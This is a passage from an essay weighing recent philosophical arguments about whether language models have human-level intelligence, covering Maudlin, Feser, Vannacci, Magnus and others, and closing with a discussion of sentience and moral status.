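A language model also can't be a table of that kind. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^80 possible strings of twenty words, roughly as many as the atoms in the observable universe. Most are nonsense, but there are still far too many sensible ones to store, so a model must compute its replies to most new questions. The most obvious reason for calling Block's machine stupid therefore doesn't apply to a language model, though computing replies isn't enough to make it intelligent, since a calculator computes too.

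Another reader asked Maudlin whether he would ever call something intelligent on the basis of its performance alone if it worked very differently from a person. He answered, "No, of course not." He thinks we should credit others with intelligence only if they do something appropriately similar to what we do. This standard also applies to people, since we don't give a student credit for answers she got from her phone, and a machine that works as we do could meet it. But Maudlin himself says we don't understand how human brains do what they do. Until we do, it will be hard to say how similar to us a machine has to be, or how different language models are.

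### Where a machine came from

Maudlin defends treating a machine's origin as evidence with an example about recognizing fruit in a grocery shop. A quick look is usually enough, but he would no longer trust one if he knew that many people had spent a long time making things that look like fruit. For the same reason, he thinks we should want better evidence from a chatbot than from a person who says the same things.

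Salvaggio makes a stronger version of this argument in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (2026). Engineers train language models to produce the kind of writing that people take as a sign of thought. If we treat that writing as proof of thought, he says, we use the same test to build the system and to evaluate it. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig accept part of this. They warn that developers may train a model narrowly on the kinds of questions in a professional exam, in which case a pass means less than a human candidate's would.

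Testers can check whether a machine only appears intelligent, much as a shopper can cut open an apple that might be wax. They can give the machine problems whose answers nobody knew when it was trained, and check the results without relying on how convincing they sound. If a program checks the machine's proofs, for example, fluent prose doesn't affect the result. Salvaggio concedes that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that codes. He thinks consoling a lonely person is different, because the person may supply all the understanding.

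Quattrociocchi and his co-authors give evidence that machines can reach the right answer in a different way from people. They cite a study in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people frequently became less confident or withheld judgement, while the models tended to stay confident. They conclude that we can't infer the underlying process from similar behaviour alone. But overconfidence is also behaviour, and the researchers found it by testing more than the final ratings. Their result is a good reason to test machines more thoroughly, and newer models may do better or worse.

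Maudlin's argument about origins supports a rule of thumb, not a definition. An apple's origin matters less once you have eaten it. Similarly, a machine's origin matters less once it has done many unrelated things that nobody could have prepared it for, unless you hold, as Maudlin does, that performance could never be enough.

### Simulation and the real thing

Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, objects that Chen and colleagues never explain what intelligence is, because they define it by "cognitive" tasks, which may only mean tasks that need intelligence. He also says their definition is too broad to distinguish intelligence from an imitation of it. A miner who defines gold as a yellow metal can't use that definition to show he has found gold, because pyrite is yellow too.

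Feser thinks ability in mathematics, language and science results from intelligence but is not what intelligence consists of. Similarly, water is clear and liquid at room temperature, but its chemistry makes it water. He defines intelligence as the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another.

Feser argues that a system that proves new theorems only seems to reason from one proposition to another, because computers respond to the physical properties of symbols and not to their meanings. He compares AI to stage magic. However good David Copperfield's tricks become, we know they aren't real magic, because we know he uses sleight of hand and illusion. In the same way, Feser says, better AI can only be a better simulation.

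The comparison works if a simulation of intelligence leaves out the intelligence. A simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet, but a simulated chess player can beat you, and a simulated sum gives you the total. If intelligence means solving problems, it seems more like chess than a storm. Feser wouldn't accept this, because he sides with critics who say that even a calculator only mimics intelligence.

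One of Feser's readers raises a harder problem, which is how a child learning to talk gets to meanings when people give it only sounds, sights and other physical signals. As far as anyone can measure, neurons also respond to voltages and chemicals, not to meanings. Feser can reply that the human intellect isn't material, a view he defends in *Immortal Souls*. His argument is much stronger if that is true, but someone who doubts it still needs a reason to think that brains can understand meanings and computers can't.

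Another reader asks whether there is any task that, in Feser's view, computers will never be able to do. Feser doesn't name one in his argument, since he considers it a simple conceptual point about the methods of AI. He therefore can't be accused of retreating each time a machine succeeds, but his argument also can't be used to predict what machines will do next.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues treat people and language models as comparable black boxes. We formed the concept of intelligence by studying people, and we don't fully understand how their minds work. But engineers designed language models, and he thinks their known mechanism, statistical prediction of the next piece of text, is enough to explain what they do. He says AGI is possible in principle, but that establishing it would require evidence that a system's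 known mechanism can't fully account for its cognitive behaviour.

It's hard to see how any machine could provide that evidence. If a machine works properly, its mechanism explains everything it does, however clever it is. The strict version of the Lovelace Test has the same fault.

"Predicting text" is also an incomplete explanation, because it describes what developers trained a model to do, not how the model does it. Natural selection favoured brains that helped our ancestors leave descendants, but this doesn't explain how a brain solves an equation, let alone show that it isn't really solving one. Bergen, one of the authors Vannacci criticizes, told Johnson that researchers have built highly capable systems but "do not understand why we were successful".

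### A tangle of abilities

The philosopher P. D. Magnus thinks Chen and colleagues ask the wrong question. In *Turing cycles* (2026), he describes human-level intelligence as a collection of related abilities that we shouldn't treat as one thing. AI may therefore have it in one sense but not in another. He also complains that they slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that makes people think of C-3PO, the robot from *Star Wars*.

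Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, support him on this point. They expect machines to combine superhuman ability in some areas with subhuman ability in others, in patterns unlike any person's. Ranking such a machine on a single scale from insect to Einstein would leave out most of what is interesting about it.

If intelligence is a mix of many abilities, the argument that one missing ability rules it out is weak, because something can lack one and still have many others. The claim that machines have reached human level is also weak, because there may be no single level to reach. A reader on Leiter Reports imagines aliens whose favourite pastime is staring at a rock. People argue over whether this is a game, since it is play but involves no strategy or choices. The word "game" worked well enough until the aliens arrived, and the reader suggests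 that we now need new categories.

Carnap did something similar with probability. As Joseph Chen recounts, Carnap found that people who argued over the definition of probability often meant either how strongly the evidence supports a claim or how often something happens in the long run. Each side thought the other's definition was wrong because the two sides were defining different things.

Abbate and Gaudenzi reject what they call "intellective biological determinism", the assumption that only abilities resembling evolved ones count as intelligence. They think it is contradictory to say that a machine makes decisions and solves complex problems but has no intelligence. They credit some machines with "ungrounded intelligence", which comes without a self, a mind or motives of its own, and reserve "cognition" for systems grounded in bodies and environments. Enactivists could accept most of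 this if they cared more about the distinction than about the word "intelligence", but they would probably still want to keep the word for grounded systems because calling something intelligent is a form of praise.

### Motives on both sides

Belkin told Johnson that the subject is emotionally charged because it challenges the idea that humans are uniquely intelligent. He compared it with Copernicus moving the Earth from the centre of the universe. This may well explain some of the resistance, but people on both sides can have other motives too. Agüera y Arcas, who says that AGI has arrived, is a vice president at Google, which sells AI, and Marcus has built much of his public reputation on criticizing AI.

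None of this shows who is right. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe began as a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and some physicists suspected that people liked the theory because it sounded like Genesis. Astronomers later found strong evidence for a hot, dense beginning, and the suspicion turned out not to matter. A suspicious motive is a reason to check an argument carefully, especially if it depends on the word of the person making it. The argument that things matter only to a living body does not depend on anyone's word, so to refute it, critics would have to find a mistake in it.

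### Intelligence and moral status

A reader on Leiter Reports says that we care whether language models are intelligent partly because we have to decide whether they are moral patients, beings whose interests count for their own sake. The reader expects society to decide that they aren't, because the alternative would be inconvenient, and concludes that language models are not humanly intelligent. The reader may be joking, but anyone who seriously reasoned this way would be defining intelligence to exclude machines.

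Many philosophers would say that moral status depends on sentience rather than intelligence. A being is sentient if it has experiences that feel good or bad to it. Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1789 that what matters about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. Similarly, it is wrong to hurt a newborn baby even though it solves no problems. On this view, proving that chatbots are or are not intelligent would not settle whether we owe them anything.

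Immanuel Kant based our duties to people on their capacity to act for reasons and govern themselves by a moral law. If he was right, some kind of intelligence does matter morally, though skill at proving theorems or writing legal letters would not be enough.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig recommend keeping intelligence separate from consciousness and sentience, since learning about a machine's feelings wouldn't change how well it does a task. They also warn against relying on a machine's own answer about whether it is conscious, because that answer depends on how its makers trained it. When they wrote, OpenAI and Google had trained their chatbots to deny being conscious. If a chatbot were trained to claim feelings, its answer would be just as unreliable.

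The requirement for a living body may be more relevant to sentience than to intelligence. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio argues that feelings such as hunger and pain arise from the way an organism regulates its body to stay alive. If he is right, a chatbot's lack of such a body is a good reason to doubt that it feels anything, even if it can prove theorems. The evidence for this causal claim comes from animals, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig doubt that we can learn much about machines from it. They say that knowing which nerve cells detect damage may help us guess whether a closely related species feels pain, but that it is unclear how to apply this to a system with no nerves.

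Another reader on Leiter Reports doubts that "a language model" is a single thing that could be intelligent, because one model may be holding many conversations at once. This hardly matters for most tests of intelligence, since we can test the model in any one conversation. But it would matter if chatbots were given the vote, because we would have to decide whether to count each model or each conversation as a voter.
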